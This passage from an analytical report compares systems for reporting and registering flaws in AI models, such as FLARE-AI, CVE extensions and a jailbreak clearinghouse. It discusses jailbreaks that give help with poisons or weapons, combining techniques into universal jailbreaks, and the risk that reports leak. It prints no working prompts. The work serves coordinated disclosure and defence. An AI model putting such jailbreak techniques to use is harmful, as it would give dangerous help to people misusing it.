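Developers and coordinators said that one of the most important facts for setting priorities is whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms. Some reports could also get the finder into legal trouble, because possessing sexual images of children, including images that a model generated, is a crime in many places. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this risk.

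Experts who find flaws wanted a new form to ask as few questions as possible, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Academic researchers doubted that an outsider could know whether a failure came from the training data or the system prompt. They also pointed out that a chatbot's flattery might do little harm to one user but a lot across millions, so FLARE-AI has separate severity ratings for individuals and society.

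### From three questions to a report for machines

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material of children, real or synthetic?

If the finder answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops and the form directs them to the appropriate authorities. The answers to the other two questions classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The chemist prompt would presumably be a vulnerability, since a poisoner could use it but nobody has yet. The finder then sees only the questions that apply to that type. Six questions are always required, and a long report can have up to 30 fields.

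The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so other programs can interpret it. The labels cover the affected system and version, the kind of harm, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the finder's plans for publication. Longpre and colleagues designed the file so software could convert it into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA, AVID and the CVE system use.

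The sample report describes an attack that recovered part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the company's programming interface. It lists the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon". The form has an optional space for statistical evidence but doesn't require the finder to say how often the attack worked. The sample also classifies the flaw as having caused real-world harm, although researchers discovered the attack through testing. An editor at an incident database might well disagree with that classification, so people using a shared form may still classify flaws differently.

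When the finder completes the report, the form suggests recipients based on the answers. If the finder names a model, the list includes its developer, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The finder can remove recipients or add others from dozens of options. FLARE-AI is designed to send the report to all of them by email or directly into their systems, but finders can instead download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

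The companies the form suggests depend on which models the finder names. Someone who has tried the chemist prompt only on Claude will probably name only Claude, which leaves the form no basis for suggesting any company except its developer, Anthropic. Security-minded finders can select competitors too, but some researchers who tried the prototype were unsure how to report a flaw in several models. CERT/CC may be the more reliable route for a jailbreak that works on several models, because its staff can look for other affected products. Carnegie Mellon University reports that FLARE-AI already connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's case platform.

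At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from FLARE-AI, and the other routes were still being built. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. If FLARE-AI sends the chemist prompt to one of these companies, staff may still close the report as out of scope.

### Whether one form would overload the recipients

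Suppose finders file 1,000 reports a year, and each goes to 12 organisations instead of one. If reading and sorting a report takes 15 minutes, the recipients' total work rises from 250 hours to 3,000. By Zhu and colleagues' estimate, notifying the same organisations by hand would take the finders at least 1,000 working days, or about 8,000 hours, so the shared form would save far more time than it adds.

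But few finders would have spent that day filling out forms. Most would have written to one company or posted the jailbreak on social media. FLARE-AI would probably create more total work than there is now, but more developers would hear about the flaw.

Some of the extra work is unavoidable because eight developers each have to test their own models. But work is wasted when 12 organisations separately discover that a report is a variant of one they have already seen. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with minor differences in wording could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. Longpre and colleagues do not include such software in their list of major design changes. It would also be hard to add while FLARE-AI keeps no reports to compare with new ones, so each recipient would have to find the duplicates itself.

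False reports would multiply in the same way. If the person behind the SQLite hoax had sent the same 55 advisories to 12 organisations, those organisations would have received 660 messages in total. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the sending system if it lacked proper access controls. They also consider anonymous reporting important for finders who fear retaliation, and stricter controls might conflict with it.

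Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or speeds up their handling, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. Their early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found before. The sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed, but could not show how a company handles a large volume of reports. A fair test would compare reports submitted through FLARE-AI with those submitted through a company's own form, measuring how many are valid, how many are duplicates and how long each takes to resolve.

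### What attackers could learn

A registry of unfixed jailbreaks would help anyone who wanted to misuse a model. Longpre and colleagues accept that collecting flaws in one place creates a target, but they say that finders control who receives a report and that FLARE-AI has no central store to steal from. Their plan also sends developers full technical details but sends incident databases only information fit for the public. They conclude that, with suitable safeguards, the benefits of better coordination outweigh the risks.

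Without a central store, attackers have one less target, but every recipient still has a copy of the report. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it each week, the chance of at least one leak among 12 recipients over seven weeks would be 57%. The finder could lower the risk by sending the exact prompt only to the developers and CERT/CC, and a description to everyone else.

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure has a different problem, because attackers could read its public model cards. Cattell and colleagues give an example in which the maker of a malware detector states that the detector can't reliably catch files compressed in a certain way and that no fix is planned. Customers need to know that before they rely on the detector, but attackers also learn what to try. Most capable attackers would probably find such a weakness anyway, so publication seems right for a detector that customers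 can supplement with other defences. The case for publication is weaker for a jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon, since the victims can't protect themselves by reading a model card.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that keeps such details private for longer. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from people whose identity it had checked, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish their work and would release figures on how often each model was broken, how severely, and how long the fix took. These figures would help customers compare models without giving anyone a working prompt.

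### How the designs handle the five tasks

| Design | Accepts the report? | Tells it apart from others? | Verifies it? | Reaches everyone affected? | Closes the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Yes, if the behaviour breaks the model card | No clear rule | Automatic tests, with a panel for disputes | Only the developer of the model named | Repeated tests on later versions |
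| AVID | Yes, for any system | Sorts by broad category | Unclear | Publishes but does not coordinate | Unclear |
| A wider CVE list | Adds poisoned data and backdoored models | Existing rules, which suit files | As now | Public records and scanners | Yes, when users replace the file |
| FLARE-AI | Yes, apart from abuse images | No, each report has its own ID | Left to recipients | Designed to, but few recipients so far | Left to recipients |
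| Independent clearinghouse | Yes, for jailbreaks | No clear rule | Its own staff and outside specialists | Yes, if developers take part | Sets an embargo and publishes repair times |

FLARE-AI is strongest at accepting and sending reports, while Coordinated Flaw Disclosure has the best proposal for verifying and closing them. If the two were combined, a finder could file through FLARE-AI, and the recipients could store the prompt and rerun it on each new version of the model. The planned AI-ISAC could also pass on warnings, but it isn't designed to number flaws or test them.

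None of the designs has a worked-out rule for deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same. If two people reported the chemist prompt through FLARE-AI, each report would get its own ID and look new.

### Who would pay for a separate registry

FLARE-AI is cheap to run because it leaves others to check the reported flaws. Reading the answers from 99 tries on each of 13 models would take 21 hours per jailbreak. A registry that checked 1,000 jailbreaks a year this way would need around 12 full-time readers, just over half the staff the National Vulnerability Database had in 2024. Automatic judges could reduce that number, but the registry would still need specialists in weapons and cybersecurity to decide whether an answer was dangerous.

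AI companies could help fund a registry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund their clearinghouse's bounties, but they don't say who would pay its staff. If the companies also paid the staff, they could press them to grade flaws leniently, since a serious jailbreak embarrasses the developer. A fee based on a company's size, whatever the registry found, would weaken that pressure. A company could still leave after a bad year unless the law required it to take part.

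Cattell and colleagues suggest that their dispute panel could be combined with the expert panels that policymakers already want for auditing AI. They expect developers and finders to settle most cases directly, without the panel, as in ordinary software. This may be optimistic while the two sides still disagree about whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities.

Governments could pay for a flaw registry, but US support for existing institutions has been unreliable. The National Vulnerability Database lost about half its funding when CISA withdrew. Changes in federal support for MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for state and local governments, have forced those governments to take more responsibility for their own defences. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial in which OpenAI's technology will help state and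 local governments find and rank vulnerabilities. An AI company can fill such a gap quickly, but it would be an awkward sponsor for a registry of its own models' flaws.

Expanding CERT/CC would cost less than founding a new body because CERT/CC already has a case platform, an AI team and contacts at many suppliers, but it would still need more people. An extra team at CERT/CC funded by several governments and companies would depend less on any one budget decision than a new agency with a single sponsor would.

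### What grouping by weakness would do to the count

A registry could save much of this money by numbering kinds of weakness instead of individual prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. This is unsurprising, because a few techniques can be combined in many ways. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, or 165 possible jailbreaks, but a registry that numbered the techniques would need only ten entries.

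Broader groups reduce the count further, but they can become too broad to be useful. FLARE-AI takes its types of flaw from the OWASP Top 10 lists, which divide AI risks into a few large classes. All 8,648 successful attacks in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied would fall under prompt injection. A registry with one entry for that class would not be overwhelmed, but the entry would apply to nearly every model and stay open for years.

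Large groups can also hide new dangers. Suppose a developer trains its model to resist role-play jailbreaks, and a finder then discovers one that still works. Staff who see an existing entry for role-play might reject the report as a duplicate, even though it shows that the fix failed.

A two-level list would avoid this. The registry would give each technique a permanent number and list example prompts under it, with their latest success rates on each model. It would add a new role-play prompt to the existing entry as another test, which would keep the list short without losing the report. The hospital could look up role-play and see that it worked in 2% of tests on one model and 40% on another. The exact prompts could stay private.

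One round of tests would take 70,200 runs, with ten examples for each of the contest's 27 strategies, 20 tries per example and 13 models. Reading the answers by hand would take about 1,170 hours at one minute each, so the registry would have to rely on automatic judges and have people check a sample. It would also need staff to decide where each new prompt belonged, since many prompts combine several strategies.
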